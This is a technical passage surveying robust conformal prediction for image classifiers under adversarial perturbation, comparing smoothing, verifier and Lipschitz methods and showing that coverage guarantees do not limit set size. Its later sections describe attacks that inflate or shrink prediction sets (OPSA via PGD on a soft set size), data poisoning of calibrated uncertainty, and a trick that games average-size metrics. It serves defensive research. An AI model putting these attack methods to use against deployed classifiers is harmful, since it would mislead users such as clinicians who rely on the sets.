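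The same bound gives a lower limit on coverage for a defender who smooths the score but keeps the original threshold. An attack can't remove the true label from the set if the label's clean score was at most q − ε/σ. In the example, this cutoff is an average score of .40, and seven of the nine calibration scores lie below it, so the limit is 7/10. Gendler and colleagues compute this limit from the sorted calibration scores. A defender can therefore keep small sets and still know how far an attack could lower coverage, but learns the limit only after calibration and can't choose it.

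Increasing σ reduces M, but it also makes the images harder to classify. The ResNet that Gendler and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 classified 90% of clean images correctly. Versions trained and tested with noise classified 75% correctly at σ = 0.25 and 48% at σ = 1. In their experiments, σ = 2ε was a good compromise. The classifier must also be trained on noisy images. With an ordinary classifier and σ = 0.5, RSCP still reached its coverage target on CIFAR-10, but its sets contained nine of the ten labels on average.

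Computing time depends on how the defender runs the noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues sent 256 copies of one CIFAR-10 image through the network together in 0.031 seconds. Running them one after another took 4.9 seconds. Ordinary conformal prediction took 0.019 seconds.

RSCP always allows for the worst attack, so on clean inputs its coverage exceeds the target and its sets are larger than necessary. Gendler and colleagues suggest using a detector to find attacked inputs and loosening the threshold only for those. This would shrink the sets on clean inputs, but the guarantee would then depend on the detector. If an attack evades the detector, as a later attack did with the one described earlier, the attacked input gets only the original threshold.

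### Exact averages and sampled ones

RSCP's proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network, so in practice the defender averages over a few hundred noisy copies of the input. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the proof doesn't cover this approximation. Gendler and colleagues had left the sampling error to future work.

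The error can matter because Φ⁻¹ magnifies small differences near 0 and 1. Suppose a label's exact average is .990 and the sampled average is .995. Even without an attack, sampling error then moves the transformed score from 2.33 to 2.58, using up half the allowance of 0.5 in the example above.

One repair is to put an error margin around every sampled average, but all the margins have to hold at once because the threshold depends on the entire calibration set. Yan and colleagues consider 10,000 calibration examples, each with a margin that holds with probability 99.9%. The probability that all of them hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

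Their method, RSCP+, avoids this by treating the sampled average itself as the score. Conformal prediction allows random scores, as in the common variant of APS, provided that calibration and test examples get the same treatment. The calibration scores then contain no error to correct. Yan and colleagues only have to connect two sampled averages for a single test example, the clean one and the attacked one, and they do so in three steps:

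- from the clean sampled average to the clean exact average, with a margin b;
- from there to the attacked exact average, with the smoothing bound ε/σ;
- from there to the attacked sampled average, again with a margin b.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N bounded random numbers can stray from its expected value: b = √( ln(1/β) / 2N ). Each use of it fails with probability at most β. To compensate, the defender computes the threshold τ for coverage of 1 − α + 2β. With Ŝ as the sampled average before any transformation, a label enters the set if

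Ŝ − b ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ ).

This proof holds for the procedure that the defender actually runs, but the sets that procedure produced contained all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. Yan and colleagues used β = 0.001 and N = 256, which gives b = .116, and ε/σ was 0.5. If τ is .64, adding b gives .756, the smoothing bound raises this to .884, and the second margin brings it to 1. No score exceeds 1, so every label enters the set. With HPS, τ is above .64 whenever the true label gets an average probability below .36 on more than about a tenth of the calibration images, which is unsurprising for a classifier that is wrong on a quarter of noisy CIFAR-10 images.

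### How PTT and RCT shrink the sets

Yan and colleagues made the sets smaller in two ways. The first, post-training transformation (PTT), changes the score without retraining the model. Loosening the threshold q by M raises coverage by roughly M times the density of true-label scores near q. If many scores lie just above q, even a small loosening adds many labels to the sets, so PTT reduces the number of scores there.

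It first replaces each score by its rank among the scores of 500 extra held-out examples, so a rank of .90 means "worse than 90% of them". It then passes the rank r through a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−400(r − 0.9))) for a 90% target. A rank of .89 becomes .02 and a rank of .91 becomes .98, so the transformed score is close to a binary indicator of whether the label fits worse than the 90% mark. Because the transformation keeps the scores in the same order, it would have no effect in ordinary conformal prediction, but it matters in RSCP+, which averages the transformed scores over the noise.

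The second method, robust conformal training (RCT), retrains the classifier's last layer to account for the correction. It splits each training batch into a small calibration part and a test part, computes a smoothed threshold, and loosens it by ε/σ. It then penalises the network when the resulting sets are large or miss the true label. RCT replaces sorting and counting with smooth approximations because neither operation has a useful gradient.

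With HPS, PTT alone reduced the average set size on CIFAR-10 from 10 labels to 2.29, a factor of 4.36, and RCT added nothing. On CIFAR-100, PTT reduced it from 100 labels to 26.06, and adding RCT reduced it to 18.30, a total factor of 5.46. On ImageNet, PTT still gave sets of 1,000 labels. They shrank to 59.12, a factor of 16.9, only when Yan and colleagues replaced one of the two Hoeffding margins with an empirical Bernstein margin, which uses the measured variance of the noisy scores. With 256 noisy copies, this replacement can reduce the margin from .116 to .070 at best. It works only for the attacked input, because the defender never sees the clean input and so can't sample around it.

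Each of these factors compares a result with the full label set, so a large factor can still leave a large prediction set. On ImageNet, a factor of 16.9 leaves an average of 59 labels. Set size also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 136 over 50 random splits. One split with 1,000 labels and 49 splits with about 40 would produce both numbers, and Yan and colleagues attribute the spread to occasional full sets.

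Proving coverage makes the sets larger, beyond the increase needed to withstand the attack. On attacked ImageNet images, the original RSCP with PTT reached 90.5% coverage with 8.5 labels per set, but it had no valid guarantee for sampled scores. Using more noisy copies reduces the extra labels. For example, raising the number of copies, N, from 256 to 4,096 on CIFAR-10 reduced the certified sets from 2.29 labels to 1.82.

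The sets grow quickly with the budget ε. With PTT, the Bernstein margin and σ = 2ε, the average set on CIFAR-10 held 2.2 labels at ε = 0.125, 3.3 at 0.25 and 5.6 at 0.5. Liu and colleagues describe ε = 0.5 as common in research on adversarial defences, and at that budget the average set holds more than half of the ten classes.

### Using the whole distribution of noisy scores

RSCP bounds the worst attack from a single number, the average score over the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the whole distribution in their method CAS, or CDF-aware sets. (The CDF, or cumulative distribution function, gives the share of scores at or below each value.)

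Two labels can both have an average score of .50 when one scores .50 on every noisy copy of the input and the other scores 0 on half of the copies and 1 on the other half. RSCP gives both averages the same upper bound under attack, which is .69 when ε/σ = 0.5. But an attack can hardly change the first label's average. Almost all noisy copies of the attacked input are points that also occur among noisy copies of the clean input, only with different frequencies, and the first label scores .50 at nearly all of them.

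CAS accounts for this by applying the smoothing bound to each score level separately. For any level t, let P(t) be the share of noisy copies that score above t. An attack can raise P(t) to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(t)) + ε/σ). The average score is the area under P(t) between 0 and 1, so adding up the raised shares over a grid of levels gives a limit on the attacked average. With a fine grid, this limit is never looser than RSCP's. It is much tighter when the noisy scores lie close together, and the two limits are equal when every score is 0 or 1.

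Zargarbashi and colleagues compared CAS with RSCP on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the citation network Cora-ML. CAS gave smaller sets at every budget and coverage level they tested, and its advantage grew with the budget. They suggest that their bound would also improve PTT. But PTT pushes scores towards 0 and 1, where the two bounds nearly agree, so the gain may be small.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also extend the approach to binary data, such as word lists, where adding Gaussian noise makes no sense. They flip bits at random instead, with one probability for zeros and another for ones. Nearly every entry in sparse data is zero, so if zeros were flipped as often as ones, false words would far outnumber the real words.

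The defender can make the correction at test time or at calibration time. At test time, the defender computes the lowest clean score that each label could have had, given the observed input, and compares it with q. This requires a bound for every label of every new input, or a thousand bounds per image on ImageNet. At calibration time, the defender computes the highest score that an attack could give the true label of each calibration example, and sets the threshold from these worst-case scores. New inputs then need no bounds. Coverage still holds because the worst-case score of the test example is exchangeable with those of the calibration examples, and the attacker can't push the test score above its worst case. With 204 calibration images and 100 test images from CIFAR-10, the calibration-time version cut the total computing time from 3.1 seconds to 0.9.

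It also allows a different repair of the sampling problem. Yan and colleagues had considered it impractical to put margins on all the calibration scores at once, but Zargarbashi and colleagues do so by dividing a small total failure probability among the scores. This widens the margins less than one might expect, because Hoeffding's margin depends on the failure probability only through its logarithm. To keep the total failure probability for 10,000 examples at 0.1%, each margin may fail with probability one in ten million. This widens each margin from .116 to .177 with 256 copies, and from .019 to .028 with 10,000. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 copies and tighter inequalities than Hoeffding's where they could. With this correction, RSCP's sets grew to nearly all ten CIFAR-10 classes at the larger budgets, while CAS's sets stayed small.

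### One certificate, or one noisy copy

Ten thousand runs of the network per input are too many for most deployed systems. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces BinCP, a method that reduces this work. BinCP compares each noisy score with a fixed cut-off and keeps a label if a large enough share p of the noisy copies pass. An attack can lower a share of p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), so the defender accepts labels down to that lower share. For p = .60 and ε/σ = 0.5, the defender accepts a label when at least 40% of its copies pass. The required share is the same for every label and input, so the defender calculates the correction once, whereas CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration example or test label. The defender still needs a margin for sampling error, but exact formulas exist for counts of passes and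 failures.

RCP1, the method that uses a single noisy copy per input, takes the idea to its limit. The score of one noisy copy can change by almost any amount under attack, so there is no useful M. What changes slowly is the probability, over the random noise, that the set contains the true label. If this probability is p for a clean input, the smoothing bound keeps it at or above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) under attack. Plotted against p, this limit curves upwards, so its average over many inputs is at least its value at the average p. Clean coverage of 1−α′ therefore guarantees attacked coverage of at least

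Φ( Φ⁻¹(1−α′) − ε/σ ).

The defender only has to calibrate for a higher coverage target. To guarantee 90% coverage under attack, the target on clean data must be 96.3% when ε/σ is 0.5 and 98.9% when it is 1. The procedure never estimates an average, so it needs no margin for sampling error.

In exchange, RCP1 certifies the procedure as a whole and guarantees little for any one input. If the set for an image contains the true label on 60% of noise draws, an attack could lower that to 40%, and the guarantee would still hold because other images make up the difference. The same image may also get different sets on different runs. This matters little when sorting millions of pictures, but a doctor who submits the same scan twice would find it hard to accept. Smoothing methods that use many noisy copies are also random, but averaging makes their sets much more stable.

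### Bounds from the network itself

Smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, but a defender who can inspect the network can bound its outputs directly. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) does this with neural network verifiers, which calculate a range certain to contain the network's output for every input within the budget.

The simplest verifiers pass ranges through the network layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, and the attacker can set a between .4 and .6 and b between .1 and .3, the unit's output lies between .5 and 1.1. The ranges are always valid but often too wide, because the calculation ignores how the units depend on one another. If two units both output a, their difference is always zero, yet the ranges alone allow anything from −.2 to .2. This excess width builds up over many layers. Exact verifiers avoid it but take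 too long on large networks. Jeary and colleagues used CROWN, which tracks linear bounds instead of plain ranges, and a slower, tighter variant called α-CROWN.

The VRCP method has the same two forms as CAS. VRCP-I runs the verifier on each test input, finds the lowest score each label could have within the budget, and compares that score with the ordinary q. VRCP-C runs the verifier on the calibration examples, finds the highest score each true label could have, and sets the threshold from those scores. Changing ε requires recalibrating VRCP-C but not VRCP-I.

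Neither form needs noise or a sampling margin, and both work for any norm the verifier supports, including L1, L2 and L∞. They also work for regression, where the prediction is an interval. Jeary and colleagues predicted the total reward in simulated games from the players' starting positions. In one game, an L∞ attack with ε = 0.04 cut the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 74.5%. VRCP-I raised it to 98.5% with intervals about 75% longer, and VRCP-C raised it to 96.6% with intervals about 65% longer.

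On images, VRCP-I made prediction sets much larger to correct a small loss of coverage. Under an L2 attack with ε = 0.03, ordinary conformal prediction on CIFAR-10 covered 87.8% of the true labels, about two points short of the target, with 1.7 labels per set. VRCP-I reached 98.6% with 4.5 labels. On CIFAR-100, it increased the set size from 6.7 labels to 22.5 to make up a loss of one point. Some of this excess may protect against attacks stronger than the 100-step PGD in the test, but much of it probably comes from loose verifier bounds. The guarantee sets a minimum for coverage but no maximum, so loose bounds can enlarge the sets without violating it.

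Verification takes about half a second per image on the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds on the larger CIFAR-100 network, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothed scores on either. Jeary and colleagues expect that on large networks, exact methods will become infeasible and approximate ones too loose.

Massena and colleagues remove the need for a verifier by using Lipschitz-bounded networks, which are designed to limit how much the output can change per unit of distance in the input. If no layer increases distances, neither does the whole network, so an attack of length ε moves the output by at most ε. If the score changes by at most L per unit of change in the output, then M = Lε, and the threshold becomes q + Lε. The defender runs the network once per input, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

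The same calculation is not useful for a network trained in the usual way, because ten layers that can each stretch distances threefold could together stretch them 59,049-fold. The limit on stretching therefore has to be built in from the start, and a defender who has already deployed an ordinary classifier would have to replace it. The limit also narrows the range of functions the network can learn, which may reduce accuracy.

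### Set sizes side by side

The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 with a 90% coverage target. The set sizes come from different networks and budgets, so only rows from the same experiment are directly comparable.

| Method | Does the proof cover the procedure as run? | Norm | Work per new input | Average set size | Inputs measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP, HPS | No, it assumes exact averages | L2 | 256 noisy copies | 2.11 at ε = 0.125 | attacked |
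| RSCP+, HPS | Yes | L2 | 256 noisy copies | 10 at ε = 0.125 | no attack named, so probably clean |
| RSCP+ with PTT, HPS | Yes | L2 | 256 noisy copies | 2.29 at ε = 0.125 | no attack named, so probably clean |
| RSCP+ with PTT, as Jeary and colleagues ran it | Yes | L2 | 1,024 noisy copies | 8.36 at ε = 0.03 | attacked |
| CAS | Yes, with its sampling correction | L2, flipped bits | 10,000 noisy copies | smaller than RSCP at every budget tested | clean and attacked |
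| VRCP-I | Yes | L1, L2, L∞ | verifier, about 0.5 seconds | 4.45 at ε = 0.03 | attacked |
| VRCP-C | Yes | L1, L2, L∞ | one ordinary run | 5.02 at ε = 0.03 | attacked |

The two results for RSCP+ with PTT look contradictory. Jeary and colleagues used a budget only a quarter as large and four times as many noisy copies, yet their sets were more than three times as large. The most likely explanation is that Yan and colleagues used a classifier trained on noisy images, while Jeary and colleagues trained theirs with only random crops and flips. Gendler and colleagues had already found that smoothing gives very large sets on a classifier that was not trained on noise. The comparison is fair to a defender who must protect an existing classifier, but it gives little evidence about one who can retrain it.

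Jeary and colleagues also found that PTT's results depend heavily on which examples are held out. In some splits the sets were reasonable, and in others they contained every label. Defenders using PTT should therefore check how set sizes vary across several splits before relying on the average.

### Weaker promises

All of these methods guard against the worst perturbation within the budget. Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, require coverage only under most perturbations. As Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it, the method scores each calibration example under many perturbations and takes a high quantile of those scores, such as the 95th percentile. It then sets the conformal threshold in the usual way, as a quantile of these values. The sets are smaller than those from worst-case methods, and the defender can trade robustness against size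 by changing the quantile taken for each example.

This guarantee is reasonable for random disturbances, such as sensor noise, but weak against attackers. Jeary and colleagues note that the perturbations must come from a specific distribution, and an attacker doesn't choose them at random. In an image with 3,072 values, a random direction typically has about 1/55 of the effect of the most damaging direction of the same length, if the score is roughly linear over such a short distance. The perturbation that PGD finds is therefore among the tiny share of perturbations that the guarantee doesn't cover.

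Another approach is to estimate from data how much the distribution of scores might shift, and to loosen the threshold accordingly. Gendler and colleagues tested one such method, by Cauchois and colleagues, against their L2 attack on CIFAR-10. It reached the 90% coverage target only with the classifier trained on the strongest noise (σ = 0.25), and fell short with an ordinary classifier and two trained on weaker noise. The method estimates the shift from clean data, which contain no information about what an attacker will do.

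Defenders can also calibrate on attacked data. Qian and Xing showed that coverage rises with the strength of the attack used in calibration, and they use this to choose the threshold. They look for a calibration attack that keeps coverage inside a tolerance band, such as 87% to 93% for a 90% target, over a continuous range of attack budgets at test time. Coverage is above 90% when the test attack is weaker than the one used in calibration and below 90% when it is stronger. The advantage of this method is that the sets don't have to allow for attacks that nobody has managed to carry out.

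Like VRCP-C, attacked calibration sets the threshold from raised calibration scores, but it uses the highest score that an attack found rather than the highest that a verifier can't rule out. The true maximum lies between the two, so calibrating on attacks gives smaller sets but fails if the real attacker searches better. The band applies to the attack used in the calibration run and carries over only to attacks that shift the scores in a similar way.

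### Matching the method to the threat

For small L2 changes to images, smoothing is the practical choice if the defender can train the classifier on noisy data. CAS, or RSCP+ with PTT, suits a defender who needs stable sets and can run the classifier hundreds or thousands of times per input. If the defender can run it only once and needs coverage only on average, RCP1 is suitable, provided that it draws fresh noise each time.

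For L∞ attacks or regression on a small network, VRCP is the better fit, and VRCP-C avoids running the verifier at prediction time. The L∞ budget in its image experiments was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, so sets are likely to be much larger at 8/255. A team building a classifier from scratch could consider a Lipschitz-bounded network, since it needs neither noise nor a verifier. For word lists and graphs, the bit-flipping version of CAS models the changes an attacker can make.

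None of these certificates covers the peer pressure that Hu and Su applied to language models. Calibrating on attacked data is currently the best defense against such threats, and defenders should regularly test it against new attacks.

The choice of ε matters as much as the choice of method. If ε is too small, the guarantee does not hold against a slightly stronger attacker. If it is too large, every user gets larger sets, even on unperturbed inputs, and the looser threshold makes it easier for an attacker to inflate them further.

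## Why a coverage guarantee does not limit set size

Every guarantee in the previous section is a lower limit on coverage. Adding labels to a prediction set can't lower coverage, so a system that meets its guarantee still meets it after an attacker adds many wrong labels to its sets. A system that returns every label for every input has 100% coverage under any attack. RSCP+ without PTT, whose proof was correct, did this.

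The average set size is the sum of two terms:

average size = P(the set contains the true label) + average number of wrong labels in the set.

Average set size is the sum of coverage and the average number of wrong labels in the set. A coverage theorem limits only coverage, while an enlarging attack increases the number of wrong labels. In a ten-class problem, a system with exactly 90% coverage can have an average set size anywhere from 0.9 to 9.9. The scores of wrong labels are not used in the proof or in calibration, because the threshold q depends only on the scores of true labels.

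An upper limit on coverage wouldn't help much either. Ordinary conformal prediction has one on clean data, but the system with 9.9 labels per set satisfies it too. The limit no longer holds under attack, because it depends on exchangeability, which fails when an attacker perturbs each input differently. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe their robust guarantee as one-sided for this reason. They considered bounding the scores from the other side, but left that to future work because it requires the clean test input. They also list set size among the limitations of their method. They designed the certificate against attackers who want to lower coverage, and an attacker may prefer to enlarge the sets or target only some labels.

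The score sometimes limits set size. With HPS, a set can hold at most 1/(1 − q) labels, which is why the toy case never gave more than two. APS has no comparable limit. If a model spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 classes and q is .90, about 900 labels enter the set. Even the HPS limit rises when the threshold q is raised, which is the usual way to restore coverage.

### The nine-score example under attack

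Suppose again that the nine calibration scores are averages over noise and that ε/σ = 0.5. As the previous section showed, the correction lowers the average probability a label needs to enter the prediction set from .40 to .226.

A clean image has four possible labels, A to D, with average probabilities of .45, .20, .20 and .15. The set is {A} with both the original threshold and the corrected one. An attacker then perturbs the image so that the probabilities become .30, .28, .25 and .17. The set is now empty with the original threshold and {A, B, C} with the corrected one.

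If A is the true label, the correction has restored coverage, but the user now has three candidates instead of one. Both thresholds give the same set on the clean image, so testing them on that image would not have shown that this could happen.

The correction also lets in labels that the attacker could not have added without it. Smoothing keeps an average probability p between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 0.5) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 0.5) under any attack within the budget. The table applies these limits to the clean image.

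| Label | Clean probability | Lowest under attack | Highest under attack | Can it pass .40? | Can it pass .226? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .45 | .266 | .646 | yes | always does |
| B | .20 | .090 | .366 | no | yes |
| C | .20 | .090 | .366 | no | yes |
| D | .15 | .062 | .296 | no | yes |

With the original threshold, an attack within the budget can only empty this image's prediction set and cannot give it more than one label. With the corrected threshold, the set always contains A, but an attack can add any or all of B, C and D, so the set can have from 1 to 4 labels.

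An attacker can push a wrong label into the original sets only if the label's clean average probability is at least .226, but after the correction, .105 is enough.

### Turning the bounds into a limit on size

The last column of the table gives a size certificate, a proved limit on how many labels the set can hold under attack. The defender computes it by counting the labels whose best reachable score passes the threshold, and here the count is four.

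The limits apply to each label separately, so a single perturbation might not put all four labels in the set. The limits don't rule out a set of four, because probabilities of .28, .24, .24 and .24 add up to one and respect every limit in the table. Whether any perturbation of this image produces those probabilities depends on the network.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* already contains the parts needed for such a certificate, although it uses them to bound coverage. For an ordinary conformal system, it defines two sets around each clean input:

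- the conservative set, with every label whose lowest reachable score is at most q;
- the restrictive set, with every label whose highest reachable score is at most q.

For any attack within the budget, the attacked set includes every label in the restrictive set and no label outside the conservative set. Massena and colleagues measure how often each set contains the true label, which gives lower and upper limits on coverage under attack. Counting the labels in each set gives lower and upper limits on size. For the image above with the original threshold, the restrictive set is empty and the conservative set is {A}.

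To correct the threshold, the defender replaces q with q + M, where M is the most an attack can move a score in either direction. A label can then enter the attacked set only if its clean score is at most q + 2M. For RSCP and for Lipschitz-bounded networks, M is proportional to ε. In such cases, an attack on a given input cannot produce a set larger than the clean set the system would produce if the defender had corrected for twice the budget and kept the noise scale σ unchanged. In the example, doubling the budget lowers the required probability to .105, and all four labels pass.

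This certificate starts from a clean input, so it is suited to testing before deployment and can't be used to check whether somebody has enlarged the set a user sees. For an input of unknown origin, the defender can only reason backwards from the observed version. The clean version lies within ε of it, so the corrected set includes every label that the ordinary set for the clean version would have contained, as Zargarbashi and colleagues point out. After the attack in the example, {A, B, C} lists the labels that the original set might have held, but the defender can't learn from it that the original set held only one of them.

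The inputs used for the certificate should be separate from the calibration set. Massena and colleagues found a subtle mistake, similar to overfitting, in the lower limits on ordinary coverage published by Gendler and colleagues and by Zargarbashi and colleagues. Both groups computed the limit from the same calibration scores they had used to set q. The figure of 7/10 in the previous section was calculated this way, so it is an estimate and not a guarantee. Computing the limits on another evaluation set, drawn independently from the same source, fixes the mistake.

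The same precaution works for set size. Suppose the defender computes the certified maximum set size for 1,000 fresh clean inputs, and no set can exceed four labels. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95% confidence that the average certified maximum for new clean inputs is at most about 0.16 labels above the measured average.

The extra computation is usually small, because a smoothing method already estimates an average score for every label, and the verifiers that Jeary and colleagues use return both upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs. But estimated averages need error margins here too, and loose bounds would make the certificate useless, just as they make robust sets useless. With ten possible labels, for example, a certified maximum of ten is true of any classifier. A defender who wants a lower limit has to design the system for it, using guarantees that restrict how many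 labels an attack can add. A later section describes these guarantees.

### Objections

A larger set can warn the user that the model is uncertain. After the attack in the example, the model is less able to tell A from B and C, so {A, B, C} is a better answer than an empty set or {B} alone. But the attacker caused the added uncertainty, and the user will probably attribute it to the image. A doctor who gets six possible diagnoses can't tell whether the tumour is ambiguous or someone has tampered with the scan.

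Warnings also become less useful when there are too many of them. Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 scans a day, of which 50 produce more than one label, and its specialists have time to review 80. An attacker who adds labels to another 150 scans leaves 200 in the queue. If the specialists can't tell which scans were attacked, they will review on average only 20 of the original 50. Coverage may still have stayed at or above 90% throughout. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces the OPSA attack, in which the attacker similarly tries to make predictions less informative by raising the expected set size, whatever the threshold.

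Robust methods already try to keep sets small, but they usually reduce the average size over inputs that are unattacked or were attacked for a different purpose. Yan and colleagues designed PTT around the scores of true labels, whereas an attacker who wants large sets targets the wrong labels just outside the threshold. RCT penalises large sets directly, but it computes the penalty on training images with random noise, which rarely shifts an image in the most damaging direction.

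Zargarbashi and colleagues measured set size on attacked images and found it only slightly higher than on clean ones. However, they used a PGD attack designed to reduce coverage, and enlarging the set calls for different perturbations. To remove A from the set in the example, an attacker might move probability from A to a single rival, giving .27, .36, .20 and .17. With the corrected threshold, the resulting set has two labels. To enlarge the set, the attacker would instead spread the probability out, and the bounds allow a set of four labels. A small increase under a coverage attack is therefore weak evidence about the effect of an attack meant to enlarge the set.

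They also report the largest budget at which robust sets are, on average, no larger than ordinary ones, and describe robustness up to that budget as free. By this measure, the correction in the example is free, because the clean set has one label before and after. But the largest set the attacker could cause has grown from one label to four. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the correction has little effect on average set size when nobody is attacking.

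Contrary to the third reply, a valid set can still mislead, because the stated probability that it contains the true label is an average over inputs. The attack in the example also works in reverse, since if one image is within the budget of another, the second is within the budget of the first. Suppose the clean image has probabilities of .30, .28, .25 and .17, so that the corrected set is {A, B, C}. An attacker can move the probabilities to .45, .20, .20 and .15, which shrinks the set to {A}.

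If A is the true label, the set is correct and the user loses only a justified warning. If B is the true label, the attacker has removed the correct answer and left a single confident wrong one. The robust guarantee still holds, because it protects a true label only if its clean average probability is at least .40, the original threshold, and B's was .28. Images like this one are among the 10% that the guarantee allows the sets to miss.

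The corrected sets contain many of those labels on clean data, so clean coverage exceeds the target. If a system covers 97% of clean inputs and guarantees 90% under attack, an attacker may be able to remove the true label from seven inputs in every hundred without breaking the guarantee, and could choose the seven where a wrong answer does the most harm.

Poisoning can create false confidence without changing the test inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, designed attacks that manipulate the reported uncertainty of chosen examples instead of causing wrong classifications. They found that these attacks changed uncertainty more effectively than conventional poisoning, and that existing defences against conventional poisoning did not stop them. A few chosen examples barely affect average coverage, so a validity test would be unlikely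 to reveal the damage.

### When a small average size is misleading

Researchers usually compare conformal methods by average set size, preferring the method with the smallest sets among those that reach the coverage target. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) shows that a plainly worse method can win this comparison.

In their example, two doctors estimate recovery times. Past data show that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells three quarters of his patients, chosen at random, "zero to five years" and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Both doctors' intervals cover 60% of patients (for Bob, 0.75 × 80% = 60%). Bob's intervals average 3.75 years and Alice's average 4, so Bob scores better. But he has told a quarter of his patients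 something useless, and a patient who asks him twice may get two different answers.

Min and colleagues turn Bob's method into a general procedure, which they call the Prejudicial Trick. It can be added to any conformal method:

1. Choose a probability p between 1 − α and 1.
2. With probability 1 − p, return an empty set, or a single point if the prediction is a number.
3. Otherwise, return the usual set, calibrated for the higher coverage level (1 − α)/p.

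Coverage is p × (1 − α)/p = 1 − α, as before. If G(u) is the average size needed for coverage u, the trick reduces the average whenever

p · G((1 − α)/p) < G(1 − α).

The trick reduces the average set size only if the empty sets remove more labels than the extra coverage adds. Suppose a classifier needs 2 labels on average for 90% coverage and 2.05 for 95%. With p = .947, the trick gives an average of 1.94 labels, with an empty set for one input in nineteen. The average would still be below 2 if 95% coverage took 2.1 labels.

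Min and colleagues tested the trick on ten regression datasets with a 90% target. The average interval became shorter on nine of them, by between almost nothing and 5%, with coverage essentially unchanged. They had added an offset to the values being predicted, to imitate a model that doesn't fit its data. An offset makes the trick more likely to work, because a useful interval must be long enough to reach the true values, and a little extra length beyond that captures many more of them. But they also prove that the trick makes the average interval longer at every coverage level when the scores follow a Gaussian distribution. The experiments show that the usual comparison can be gamed, but they are not evidence that published methods owe their small sets to this or a similar trick.

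Changing the measure of efficiency may not solve the problem. Min and colleagues applied the trick to RAPS and scored the result on ten other published criteria, and it looked better on seven. Subgroup checks can also miss the trick, because it returns empty sets independently of the input. If the original method covers every group at the target rate, the modified one does too.

One proposed additional measure, interval stability, is the variance in set size when the same algorithm runs repeatedly on the same input with the same calibration data, averaged over inputs. Despite the name, a higher value means less stable sets. A deterministic method scores zero. The trick scores above zero on all ten datasets, but so does localised conformal prediction, a legitimate method that adapts interval length to each input, when its scale estimator is retrained between runs. On two datasets, localised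 conformal prediction scores higher on average than the trick. A high value is therefore a reason to examine a method more closely, but it does not prove that the method uses the trick.

The measure would also quantify how much RCP1's sets vary in size between runs. It would not detect changes in their contents, so a method that returned {A, B} on one run and {C, D} on the next would score zero.

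Running the same scan again does not reveal an attack if the system is deterministic, because a perturbed scan gives the same altered set every time. An attack can also leave the average set size unchanged. Suppose every clean set in a batch of 1,000 has two labels, and an attacker removes a label from 50 sets and adds one to another 50. The average is still two, and if all the removed and added labels are wrong, coverage doesn't change either. To find those 100 sets, a tester has to compare the clean and attacked sets for each input and count the added and removed labels separately.

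## Testing whether perturbed inputs change set size

A size test measures how many labels an attacker can add to or remove from a prediction set within the budget ε. Because set size is a count and has no useful gradient, attackers optimise a smooth approximation of it.

### A count with a gradient

Set size is a sum over all labels, with a one for each label that passes the threshold and a zero for each that fails. The soft set size replaces the ones and zeros with numbers in between:

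M_T(x) = Σₖ σ( (fₖ(x) − τ) / T ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

fₖ(x) is the model's output for label k, with higher values for a better fit, and τ is the lowest output that gets a label into the set. In the nine-score example, the outputs are probabilities and τ is .40. The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half for a label exactly on the threshold. The temperature T sets how steeply it rises. As T approaches zero, the soft size approaches the actual number of labels in the set.

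Suppose an image has probabilities of .38, .35 and .27, so its set is empty. With T = .05, the soft size is .40 + .27 + .07 = .74. If a small perturbation changes the probabilities to .39, .38 and .23, the set is still empty, but the soft size rises to .88. The attacker now knows that this direction brings the two most likely labels closer to the threshold.

The attacker takes PGD steps that raise M_T to enlarge the set, or lower M_T to shrink it. A label at a distance of 5T from the threshold τ has about 1/38 as much influence on the gradient as a label on the threshold. If T is too small, hardly any label affects the gradient and the search stalls, as it would with the real count. If T is too large, all labels have about equal influence, including those that no perturbation could bring near τ.

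### How OPSA works without knowing α

An attacker who knows τ can use the soft set size directly. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't, because the defender chose α and calibrated in private. Their attack, OPSA, uses the true label's own output in place of τ. It looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

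Σₖ σ( (fₖ(x+δ) − f_y(x+δ)) / T ),

where y is the true label. The outputs are logits, the raw numbers that a network produces before it converts them into probabilities.

With a small T, this sum counts the labels that the model ranks above the true one, plus one half for the true label. If the attack pushes the true label down to fifth place, any threshold loose enough to keep it also keeps the four labels above it, so a set that covers this image has at least five labels, whatever α is. The reference has to be the output on the perturbed image because the attack changes the scores of both the true label and the other labels.

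Bao and colleagues start from a random perturbation within the budget and take ten PGD-style steps that raise this sum. The attacker needs the model's gradients and the true label, but not α or the calibration data. An attacker without the true label could use the model's top prediction on the clean image, which is usually right.

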